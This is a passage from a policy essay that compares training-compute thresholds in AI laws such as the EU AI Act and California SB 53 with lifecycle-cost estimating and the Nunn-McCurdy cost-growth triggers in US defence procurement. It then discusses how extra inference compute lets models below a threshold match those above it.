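# Lifecycle Costs as an Alternative to Training-Compute Thresholds in AI Regulation

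## Training-compute thresholds and the laws that use them

Most laws on advanced AI use the amount of computation that went into training to decide which models they cover. A training-compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer, such as testing for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents to a government. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26.

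After its release, a model may run for years, serve hundreds of millions of people, and need staff and money to oversee it. Defence and infrastructure planners add up such costs from development to disposal and call the total the lifecycle cost. AI rules could use these later costs alongside training compute or instead of it. Judging that idea requires separating three questions: which models a rule should cover, what their developers must then do, and who pays for the checking. Training-compute thresholds mainly determine which models are covered.

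### Operations, training and use

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. The "compute" of a job is the total number of these operations it took. This differs from speed, which chip makers give in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens compute to the distance a car has travelled.

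Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a worked case. Nvidia's A100, a chip common in AI data centres, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, so one chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20. At that rate 10,000 of them would reach the European line in a little over five weeks and the Californian line in about a year. (Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so actual runs take longer.)

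A language model consists largely of numbers called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous and varied body of text while the training program adjusts the weights step by step to improve the model's predictions. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model on narrower material and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to shape how it responds. Deployment means putting the finished model to use. Each use is called inference, in which the model takes an input and computes an output. A single request needs far less compute than a training run. But according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, inference for all users combined can use several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more compute than training.

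There are two usual ways to estimate training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends that developers report both estimates. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run, and the share of their capacity in use. The other method uses the size of the model and the amount of training text, and a common approximation is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). By that approximation, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

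People disagree about how much of this work counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that the research relating compute to performance measured pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only around 1% more compute (at most about 14%, excluding one small robotics model). Downstream companies also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so someone would have to keep re-measuring its compute. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act instead counts all activities that aim to improve a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training data produced by AI models). Generating that data is inference, so the EU's count already includes some inference compute.

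The 1% figure is out of date. Erben and colleagues put the post-training share at about 20% for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and say they would probably not have expected such a shift a year earlier. They propose counting everything that contributes directly to the deployed model's weights, with specific exclusions. Even a complete count would not capture how much post-training can improve a model. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training methods can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, and these methods use far less compute.

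### What the line is for

The case for compute thresholds starts from scaling laws, the measured finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. Practical abilities also improve, but less evenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from how the tests are scored. Either way, a regulator who cannot predict which ability will appear next has reason to scrutinize the largest training runs most closely.

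Heim and Koessler think training compute is currently the most suitable metric for this purpose, and most of their reasons are practical. Compute tracks capability, and therefore risk, though imperfectly. It is easy to calculate, and a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, whereas the number of users becomes known only after release. A developer who uses less compute to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model, so evasion is partly self-defeating. Outsiders, such as the cloud companies that rent out chips, can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because compute costs money, a compute threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply and spares small developers.

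Some of these advantages are better established than others. Early knowledge seems solid. Erben and colleagues think a developer would typically know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run that it will cross a threshold, because spending that much money requires planning. Outside checking is still mostly a possibility. A regulator could compare the two estimates of a model's compute, ask cloud companies for their records, or protect whistleblowers, but they expect that thorough verification would need new legal powers or international agreements. The most important advantage, the link to capability, has weakened since 2024, partly because models now gain ability from computation at the time of use.

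Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for a model's capability and an even cruder one for its risk, because some very large models may be harmless while some small ones may not be. They therefore propose using a compute threshold only as an "initial filter". A model that crosses it should come to the regulator's attention, and its developer should have to spend money on understanding the risks. Closer and more expensive examination, such as tests of what the model can do, should then determine which safeguards it needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards at the threshold itself, provided the developer can drop them later if they prove unnecessary.

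A training-compute threshold saves money by limiting which models must be tested. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the autumn of 2024, argued that without a threshold regulators would have to demand costly tests of every new model, which the largest companies could afford and many startups could not. This is a good argument for having some filter but a weaker one for using training compute, because a law could also sort developers by another number that is cheap to measure, such as revenue, and several laws now do.

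### The laws in December 2026

The United States was the first country whose government adopted a training-compute threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected its weights, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. No model on the market exceeded that threshold at the time. President Trump revoked the order when he took office. California's legislature also passed a bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, questioning whether cost and computation were the right test.

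Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model with such capabilities is classified as posing systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets the threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its own assessment.

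The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act under Article 51(3), and the study for its Joint Research Centre advised raising it to 10^26. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the threshold was still 10^25 in late August 2026.

California's second attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and has served as the American template. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its strictest rules for developers with revenue above $500 million. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), says the law lets companies design their own risk management but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies the means to check it. According to the report, one of the choices California still has to make in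 carrying out the law is which companies it should cover.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act had a similar training-compute threshold, a floor of $100 million in compute cost, and a provision for distilled models, which are smaller models that learn from the outputs of a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost floor and the distillation provision and substituted California's language. These changes made the law simpler but also easier to avoid, because distillation is one of the cheaper ways to get a capable model without a large training run.

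| Law | Line in training compute | What crossing it means | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, which the provider may rebut | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Frontier model; strictest duties only above $500 million in revenue | Enacted 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act (amended March 2026) | 10^26 operations | As in California | Enacted |
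| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | As in California | Enacted |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Notice to the government, with security and red-teaming reports | Revoked |

No federal statute sets a training-compute threshold. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

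- The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, prescribes the least. It relies on independent organisations to verify models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is a licensing law, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues see this as formalising what the Trump administration already does.
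- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The published accounts of these bills describe duties and powers in some detail but hardly describe what the bills would cover. Hashim and colleagues give no figure in FLOP or dollars for any of the three. The sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), also gives no figure and uses only the term "frontier models".

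FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte put forward in June 2026. That draft used the same 10^26 training-compute threshold as California, according to the Center for Data Innovation. It defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to a report carried by ArcaMax. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the version of FRONTIER Obernolte introduced in July kept the idea of requirements that vary with the developer's size. Trahan's revision may have changed the details, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

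The SAFE AI Act's power over inputs could extend to compute, an obvious input. A limit on compute would impose a duty on companies the Act already covers, whereas existing statutes use the compute figure only to decide which companies are covered.

### Too many models above a fixed line

The usual objection to these laws is that their thresholds stay fixed while training compute grows. The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half, so many developers soon pass a threshold that only the leader could once reach. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model above 10^26 operations, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The Center for Data Innovation cites these figures as evidence that a rule meant for a handful of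 systems will end up covering a couple of hundred, and calls the result a compliance tax on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

These counts are cumulative, so a model that nobody has improved since 2025 still appears in the 2030 total, and one company may account for many of the models. The number of companies with duties would therefore be well below 200, and lower still where a revenue condition applies. But if a regulator has to examine each model, its workload would depend on the full count.

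The complaint is stronger against a lower threshold. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, was circulating a draft federal bill that treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that as written "it will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the opening of his post. He allowed that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, so he was objecting at least partly to the threshold. It is plausible that the bill would cover more companies over time, since cheaper chips and better methods bring any fixed threshold within reach of smaller firms. But "most of Silicon Valley" looks like an exaggeration, because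 many AI startups build on other companies' models and never do a large training run.

Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said within days that it would revise the draft. Moving the compute threshold would satisfy the critic who thought the bill covered too many companies, but not those who thought it asked too little of them.

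Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the thresholds can be updated. Erben and colleagues would use a FLOP threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, rather than tie it to a fixed level of ability. They suggest that the EU review its threshold twice a year and raise it to 10^26, because 10^25 includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Another option they give is to peg the threshold to the frontier, for instance at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If Epoch's projection holds, some way of updating the threshold will be necessary, since a fixed threshold of 10^26 would cover about 30 models by 2027.

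Under a moving threshold, a company can count its own operations but cannot easily know how it ranks against rivals that keep their figures private, so it might learn only after training whether it is on the list. A regulator could reduce this problem by publishing a number at each review and keeping it until the next, which gives most of the certainty of a fixed threshold.

The harder objection is that there are also reasons to lower the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute about every nine months. On that estimate, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in two and a half years. A threshold that rose with the frontier would by then exclude new, cheaper models with the same ability. That is acceptable if the purpose is to alert governments when each new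 ability first appears, so they have time to prepare. It is a poor design if the ability turns out to be dangerous in anyone's hands, because the rule would stop covering models with that ability just as more people could afford to build them. Erben and colleagues present this choice of purpose to policymakers as an open question. In Europe, the Commission's power to classify models below the threshold covers part of the gap, but the Commission can only use it on models it knows about.

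## How defence and infrastructure planners count lifecycle cost

Planners of warships, highways and public buildings compare their options by lifecycle cost because these assets need staff, energy and repairs for decades. In the United States, Congress has also attached legal consequences to some of these estimates, so there is a record of how cost estimates work as legal triggers.

### What the total includes

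The Pentagon's cost office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), sets the definitions for American weapons. In CAPE's *DoD Cost Estimating Guide* (2025), lifecycle cost means everything a programme costs across four categories. CAPE's *Operating and Support Cost-Estimating Guide* (2014) describes them in detail:

- Development covers design studies, prototypes, testing, and the engineers and managers who do this work.
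- Procurement (the 2014 guide calls it investment) covers producing the equipment and putting it into service, including the first spare parts, training equipment and any new buildings.
- Operating and support covers everything from first deployment until the last unit retires, such as crews, fuel, repairs, software maintenance and upgrades.
- Disposal covers dismantling, decontamination and hazardous waste, less the value of anything the government can recycle.

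CAPE wants the estimate to include every cost of the programme, whichever budget pays for it. Otherwise a programme office could make its system look cheap by leaving out the cost of crews funded from the personnel budget and hangars funded from the construction budget.

The purchase price is a much smaller figure. Even the Pentagon's "acquisition cost", which includes development and system-specific facilities as well as the equipment, stops when the system enters service. Total ownership cost is larger than lifecycle cost, because it adds infrastructure and business costs that officials do not necessarily charge to the programme. (Commercial buyers use "total cost of ownership" more loosely, usually for the price plus running costs. They rarely list development separately, since the seller has already built it into the price.)

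Planners use lifecycle costing to find the cheapest way to do a given job over the whole life of the system. In a cost-benefit analysis, they also estimate the value of the job, so they may find that no version of a bridge is worth building.

For most weapons, the largest category is operating and support. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress, puts it at about 70% of lifecycle cost. Other estimates run from 60% to 75%. The share varies by type of system. A warship needs a crew, fuel and dockyard time every year, while a tactical missile may spend most of its life in storage. CAPE cautions that the percentages it calculated for seven types of system may not hold for missiles. Early design decisions fix much of this spending. Once a navy has chosen a ship's engine and crew size, it can do little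 to change the fuel and wage costs.

Analysts have to estimate these costs long before anyone pays them. At first they adjust the known cost of a similar system, or use a statistical formula that relates cost to features such as weight. Once the system is in service, they can extrapolate from its actual costs. CAPE also has them change one assumption at a time to see which ones affect the total most, and report money already spent separately from costs still to come. This matters when someone proposes cancelling a programme, because cancellation can save only the costs still to come.

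Software does not fit this method well, since its developers may not know what it will have to do in ten years. If a Pentagon software programme has no defined schedule or long-range plan, officials use five years of estimated costs to decide its size category, and therefore how closely CAPE examines it. The programme must then update its estimate every year.

### Discounting and the choice of rate

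A dollar due in forty years is less of a burden than a dollar due today, because in the meantime the government can put the money to other uses or borrow less. Planners who compare options therefore convert each future cost into a present value, the sum that would grow to cover it by the time it falls due. The formula is

PV = C₀ + C₁/(1 + r) + C₂/(1 + r)² + … + C_T/(1 + r)^T

where C₀ is the cost today, C₁ the cost in one year's time and so on, T is the last year of the system's life, and r is the discount rate. If the costs leave out future inflation, the rate has to leave it out as well.

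Suppose bridge A costs 100 to build and 2 a year to maintain, while bridge B costs 75 to build and 4 a year to maintain. Both carry the same traffic for 50 years. Because the yearly cost is constant, its total discounted value is that cost multiplied by (1 − (1 + r)^−50)/r, where r is the discount rate. The multiplier is about 25.7 at a rate of 3% and 9.9 at 10%. At 3%, bridge A costs 100 + 2 × 25.7, or about 151, and bridge B costs 75 + 4 × 25.7, or about 178.

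| Discount rate | Bridge A | Bridge B | Cheaper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 200 | 275 | A |
| 3% | 151 | 178 | A |
| 7% | 128 | 130 | A, barely |
| 10% | 120 | 115 | B |

Bridge B saves 25 in construction and costs an extra 2 a year. Without discounting, the extra payments come to 100 over the fifty years. At a discount rate of 10%, they are worth about 20 today, less than the saving. The two bridges cost the same at a rate of about 7.8%.

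So a high discount rate favours projects that are cheap to build and expensive to maintain. It also reduces the present value of closure costs to almost nothing. If demolishing either bridge at the end of its life cost 50, that would add about 11 to the present value at 3% and less than half a unit at 10%.

The right discount rate depends on what the money could otherwise earn and on how much weight today's decision should give to the people who will pay the later bills, rather than on any fact about the bridges. US budget guidance issued in 1992 used 7% above inflation for most public investments, because that was roughly what private capital earned before tax. Someone who thinks taxpayers in 2070 should count as much as taxpayers now will want a lower rate. An analyst who can choose the rate can sometimes determine which option looks cheapest, so it is safer for an agency to fix the rate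 before it sees the options.

The assumed lifetime can also reverse the ranking. At 3%, bridge B is cheaper if both stand for less than about 16 years.

### Roads and federal buildings

Federal agencies use the same arithmetic for energy and water projects in their buildings. Following Handbook 135, a manual from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), they add up the present values of the initial investment, replacements, energy, water, and maintenance and repair, then subtract the equipment's remaining value at the end. An agency choosing between two heating systems takes the one with the lower total. The Department of Energy sets the discount rate for these projects each year, with a floor of 3% above inflation, so agencies cannot choose their own.

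The Federal Highway Administration's guidance on road surfaces counts the time and fuel that drivers lose while crews repair the road, even though no agency pays for them. A cheap surface that needs frequent repair may save a highway department money but still be a poor choice for the public. The guidance recommends showing these user costs separately because they can be much larger than the agency's own costs. It also recommends comparing surfaces over at least 35 years, so that the comparison includes at least one major repair.

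In 1995 Congress required lifecycle cost analysis for projects of $25 million or more on the National Highway System, but it dropped the requirement three years later. Many states still use the method to choose between designs, but a high lifecycle cost does not subject a road to any special regulation.

### Cost growth as a legal trigger

A weapons programme's cost figures can have legal force. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 requires the Pentagon to track two unit costs for each major weapons programme. One is the total acquisition cost (development, procurement and related construction) divided by the number of units. The other is procurement cost alone divided by the number of units procured. Officials compare both with the programme's original baseline estimate and with the latest approved one, called the current baseline.

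Until December 2025 a separate law applied a similar test to operating and support costs. These are the percentages of growth at which each test took effect, with the Nunn-McCurdy figures as CAPE gave them in September 2025:

| Test | Growth over latest estimate | Growth over original estimate | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nunn-McCurdy, significant breach | 15% | 30% | In force |
| Nunn-McCurdy, critical breach | 25% | 50% | In force |
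| Critical growth in operating and support cost | 25% | 50% | Repealed December 2025 |

After a significant breach, the programme must notify Congress and submit a detailed report. After a critical breach, the Pentagon must find the root cause and estimate what the programme would cost both as planned and with reduced requirements. Within 60 days of the report to Congress, it must either terminate the programme or certify in writing that the programme is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would do the job, that the new cost estimate is reasonable, that the programme matters more than the programmes that will lose funding to it, and that its managers can control costs from now on. The law presumes termination, according to the section title in PolicyRisk's *Breach of Critical Cost Growth Threshold*, a copy of the US Code from April 2026.

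A programme that survives loses its most recent milestone approval, the formal permission to move to the next phase. The Pentagon must restructure the programme and grant a new approval before signing new contracts for it or extending existing ones. It must also tell Congress which other programmes lost funding as a result.

The trigger depends on how much a programme's cost grows, regardless of its size. A $5 billion programme breaches it if unit cost rises by half, while a $100 billion programme that keeps to its estimate never does. A compute threshold, by contrast, applies the same number to everyone. The growth trigger also gives officials a reason to start with a generous estimate, or to replace the estimate once costs have risen. For years programmes could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline, so in 2006 Congress added a comparison with the original baseline.

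Dividing by the number of units also means that unit cost can rise while total spending falls. A programme might plan to spend $2 billion on developing an aircraft and $8 billion on buying 100 of them, for a unit cost of $100 million. Congress then halves the order, and the 50 remaining aircraft cost $4.5 billion to buy. Total spending has fallen by more than a third, but the unit cost has risen to $130 million because fewer aircraft share the cost of development, and that increase is a critical breach against the current baseline. By law, the programme keeps its milestone approval if officials find that the change in quantity explains nearly all the growth, but it must still go through certification.

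Most importantly, the Nunn-McCurdy Act covers only acquisition costs. If operating and support make up 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost, the Act applies to only the other 30% or so, and an aircraft whose maintenance costs double after delivery does not breach its limits.

Congress had tried to cover the remaining 70% with sustainment reviews. Under the earlier version of the law, each military department had to review a major system within five years of its entering service and every five years after that, and prepare an independent estimate of its remaining lifetime cost. If operating and support costs had reached the critical level, the department had to submit a plan to reduce them or certify that national security made the growth necessary.

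The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 replaced this system. President Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's summary, *FY2026 NDAA*. The new test, according to the text reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Sustainment Reviews*, is whether weapons are ready for use. If a weapon system misses its availability goals two years in a row, the department must explain why and present a plan to fix the problem. The only remaining mention of cost is a requirement to summarize how the department is meeting its readiness goals as cost-effectively as practicable. GAO's April 2026 audit was the last that Congress had ordered on the old reviews.

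Pentagon policy still has programmes update their operating and support estimates every year and explain any large change, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*. The same 2025 act gave the official in charge of a weapon's upkeep equal rank with its programme manager, which War on the Rocks sees as a sign that upkeep and its cost will get more attention. But cost growth after purchase no longer forces anyone to certify or remedy anything. The Nunn-McCurdy chapter, by contrast, was still in the Code in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Unit Cost Reports*. *H.R. 4372* (2025), a House bill from Representative John Garamendi, proposed speeding up the Nunn-McCurdy process by having officials decide whether a breach has occurred within 30 days of receiving a unit cost report.

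### Sentinel and the F-35

The largest recent breach concerns Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's unit cost had risen by at least 37%, a critical breach. The Pentagon's review, finished in July 2024, put the cost of a modified programme at about $141 billion, 81% above the September 2020 estimate of roughly $78 billion. The Pentagon certified that the programme should continue, but withdrew its milestone approval and ordered a restructuring.

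Most of the growth came from the ground installations and very little from the missile. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that the change from Minuteman to Sentinel involves replacing more than 600 facilities across five states. The programme had new plans by February 2026, two years after the breach, but GAO was still warning of delays.

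The Nunn-McCurdy Act does not cover operating and support cost, so the rising cost of sustaining the F-35 fighter did not count as a breach. In April 2024 GAO reported that the estimated cost of sustaining the American F-35 fleet over its lifetime had risen 44%, from $1.1 trillion in 2018 to $1.58 trillion in 2023. A longer planned service life, now running to 2088, accounts for part of the increase, but over the same period the services cut the number of hours they planned to fly the aircraft.

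These trillion-dollar totals are undiscounted. The sample tables in CAPE's 2025 guide show costs with and without inflation, and neither version is discounted. At a discount rate of 3%, a dollar that the Air Force spends on the F-35 in 2088 had a present value of about 15 cents in 2023. The Congressional Budget Office's *Availability, Use, and Operating and Support Costs of F-35 Fighter Aircraft* (2025) puts the F-35's operating and support costs at more than $5 billion in 2023. It also found that F-35s were available for use less often than other fighters of the same age.

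### How accurate the estimates were, and what breaches changed

Early estimates of acquisition cost have usually been too low. A 2006 RAND study of completed weapons programmes found that costs had grown by an average of 46% over the estimates made at the start of full development, after adjusting for inflation and changes in quantity. GAO counted 74 Nunn-McCurdy breaches between 1997 and 2009 in 47 programmes, or about one major programme in three.

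Estimates of operating cost look no better. The military departments reviewed 36 systems for fiscal years 2023 and 2024, and GAO reports that 14 of them had critical growth. Another 16 had smaller changes. For the remaining six, nobody could tell, because the departments had no earlier estimate to compare with. So among the systems that anyone could check, nearly half had passed the critical line. Some of the individual figures from earlier reviews are startling:

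| System | Growth in estimated operating and support cost | Compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EA-18G electronic-warfare aircraft | 219% | 2003 baseline |
| F/A-18E/F fighter | 179% | 2012 estimate |
| CH-47F transport helicopter | 208% | Original baseline |
| CROWS remote-controlled gun mount | 335% | 2017 estimate |

Some of this growth came from decisions to keep systems longer or buy more of them, rather than from bad forecasting. Of the 14 systems with critical growth in 2023 and 2024, 12 were to stay in service longer than planned, and for 11 the departments had bought more units. The Navy extended the life of its MH-60S helicopter from 30 years to 50. At a constant yearly cost, that alone would raise lifetime operating cost by two thirds, enough to pass both critical lines. Yet keeping an old helicopter may well be cheaper than buying a new one. The Pentagon also calculated cost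 per unit per year, which removes most of this effect.

Other causes do look like errors. Eleven of the 14 earlier estimates left out costs that the later ones included. The estimate for one family of Army trucks omitted several thousand vehicles, and the one for the Gray Eagle drone omitted contractors. For ten systems, the departments reported unplanned costs, such as larger crews or more expensive fuel.

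These figures led to few changes in plans. The Secretaries of the Army and Navy certified the growth in all 14 systems as necessary for national security. Critical Nunn-McCurdy breaches have also usually ended in certification, but the Pentagon cancelled a naval missile-defence system in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009, each after a critical breach. All three also had serious delays or technical trouble, so it is hard to know how much the breaches contributed to the cancellations. The Act may also have kept some managers from letting costs rise, and those cases would not appear in a count of breaches.

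The services sometimes worked to improve maintenance even when they certified cost growth, as the Navy did with its F/A-18E/F and EA-18G aircraft. Inspecting one component before it wears out beyond repair saves $140 million a year, according to programme documents that GAO examined. It is less clear whether the reviews caused such savings. The Army, for example, reported better maintenance of its CH-47F after a 2021 review, but it had begun that work in 2014.

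The gun mount is the best test of the law, because the Army admitted that it had caused part of the cost growth and submitted a plan to reduce costs. The plan included a software update to warn soldiers who switch the mount on while its travel locks are still engaged, which can break the housing. The Army planned to release the update in February 2023 but released it in August 2024. By July 2025, units had reported installing it on fewer than half of the mounts. The officials who sent out the instruction had no authority to make units comply, and they began tracking installation only after GAO asked about it. GAO estimates that updating the remaining mounts would save more than $130 million over the roughly 30 years the mounts have left. The trigger identified a real and fixable problem, but the law made no one responsible for ensuring that the fix reached the field.

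Both laws were written to protect budgets, and neither tests whether a weapon is dangerous to the people who use it or live near it. The Pentagon handles that through separate safety rules. The 14 systems with critical growth included Army cargo trucks, while a cheap weapon that stayed on budget would have passed no matter how much harm it could do. Sentinel's price rose by 81%, from $78 billion to $141 billion, mainly because of silos, launch centres and other ground works, and the increase did not make the missile more destructive. Anyone who wanted to use cost as a trigger for AI safety rules would therefore need separate evidence that danger rises with cost.

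## Compute per task and what a model can do

An AI model, unlike a missile, often becomes more capable when its user spends more on running it. The extra money buys more computation for each task, so the same weights can produce a better result.

Per-task inference is the compute used for one request or job. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls it "inference compute per request" to distinguish it from the total a company uses to serve all its users. A job may be a question that takes seconds or a project that occupies thousands of copies of a model for days.

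### How extra computation improves a result

Language models produce text one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the model's weights. A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers therefore does more computation than one that answers at once. It can split the problem into steps and correct mistakes along the way. OpenAI trained its o1 model, announced in September 2024, to reason at length before answering.

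A user can also run a model many times and keep the best result. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500.

Someone still has to pick out the right answer, which is easy for computer programs because a tester can run them. In a note on measuring model ability, the evaluation group METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, a programming system that solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. Where no automatic check exists, developers take a majority vote or have another model score the answers. METR also cites research in which both methods stopped helping after several hundred attempts.

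In games, a program can search through possible moves and replies. According to Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero reached an Elo rating of about 5,185 with search. The same trained network without search rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning.

The newest method is to assign a task to a team of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a command line, and agents in a team can divide the work and message each other.

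### From 10^24 to 10^27

These methods lead to a short argument against relying on training compute:

1. Laws use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do.
2. Extra inference raises what a model can do and adds nothing to its training compute.
3. So a model below the threshold can match one above it, and its developer escapes the duties.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, made this argument in February 2025 in an earlier version of the same paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. It includes a rule of thumb for converting one kind of compute into the other:

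effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Those four extra orders of magnitude of inference are equivalent to 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model should perform like one trained with 10^26.8, or about 6 × 10^26, FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27, which is well above the American thresholds.

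The 0.7 is a middling value. In the research Ord cites, a tenfold increase in inference compute is worth between half an order of magnitude and a full order of magnitude of pre-training compute, which would place the example anywhere from 10^26 to 10^28. Pistillo and Villalobos give different rates for different tasks. In general, two to three extra orders of magnitude of inference compute save about two orders of training compute, and then ability usually levels off. In mathematics and coding, the tradeoff continues for longer, and five to six extra orders save three to four. By their figures, Ord's model would reach about 10^26 on general tasks and somewhat more in mathematics. Even the lowest of these estimates reaches the American threshold, so the choice of rate matters less than whether the tradeoff holds over a ten-thousandfold increase in inference compute.

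The starting point of the increase also matters. Pistillo and Villalobos start from the inference compute of a "compute-optimal" model, one whose developer has balanced its size against the amount of training text to get the best performance for the compute. They write that such a model's inference compute is roughly proportional to the square root of its training compute. This is because a compute-optimal developer uses text in proportion to the number of parameters, commonly about 20 tokens for each. At six operations per parameter per token, training a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, so N grows with the square root of training compute. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so inference compute per token also grows with the square root of training compute.

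For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, this gives about 90 billion parameters and 1.8 × 10^11 operations per token. Pistillo and Villalobos define inference per request, but their baseline for such a model, around 10^11 operations, is the compute for a single token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would be three orders of magnitude above it. Their worked example also miscounts an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 as three orders of magnitude, when it is four. "Ten thousand times the inference" could therefore mean 10,000 tokens if the baseline is one token, or 10 million if it is an ordinary answer. Many reasoning models use 10,000 tokens on one hard question.

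Ten million tokens of inference takes little compute. For the 10^24 model, it takes about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, which is an hour and a half on one A100 chip at full speed and about two millionths of the training compute. Someone who wanted a good result on a few important tasks could afford that. A company serving the public could hardly do it for every request, and Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the expense may deter developers from using inference to avoid the law. Ord likewise expected the very large multipliers to appear first on a small number of important tasks.

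### The o1 and DeepSeek-R1 examples

Writers who make this argument usually point to the first reasoning models. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1-high, a version of o1 set to reason at length, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. The score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. Epoch thinks the extra training took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

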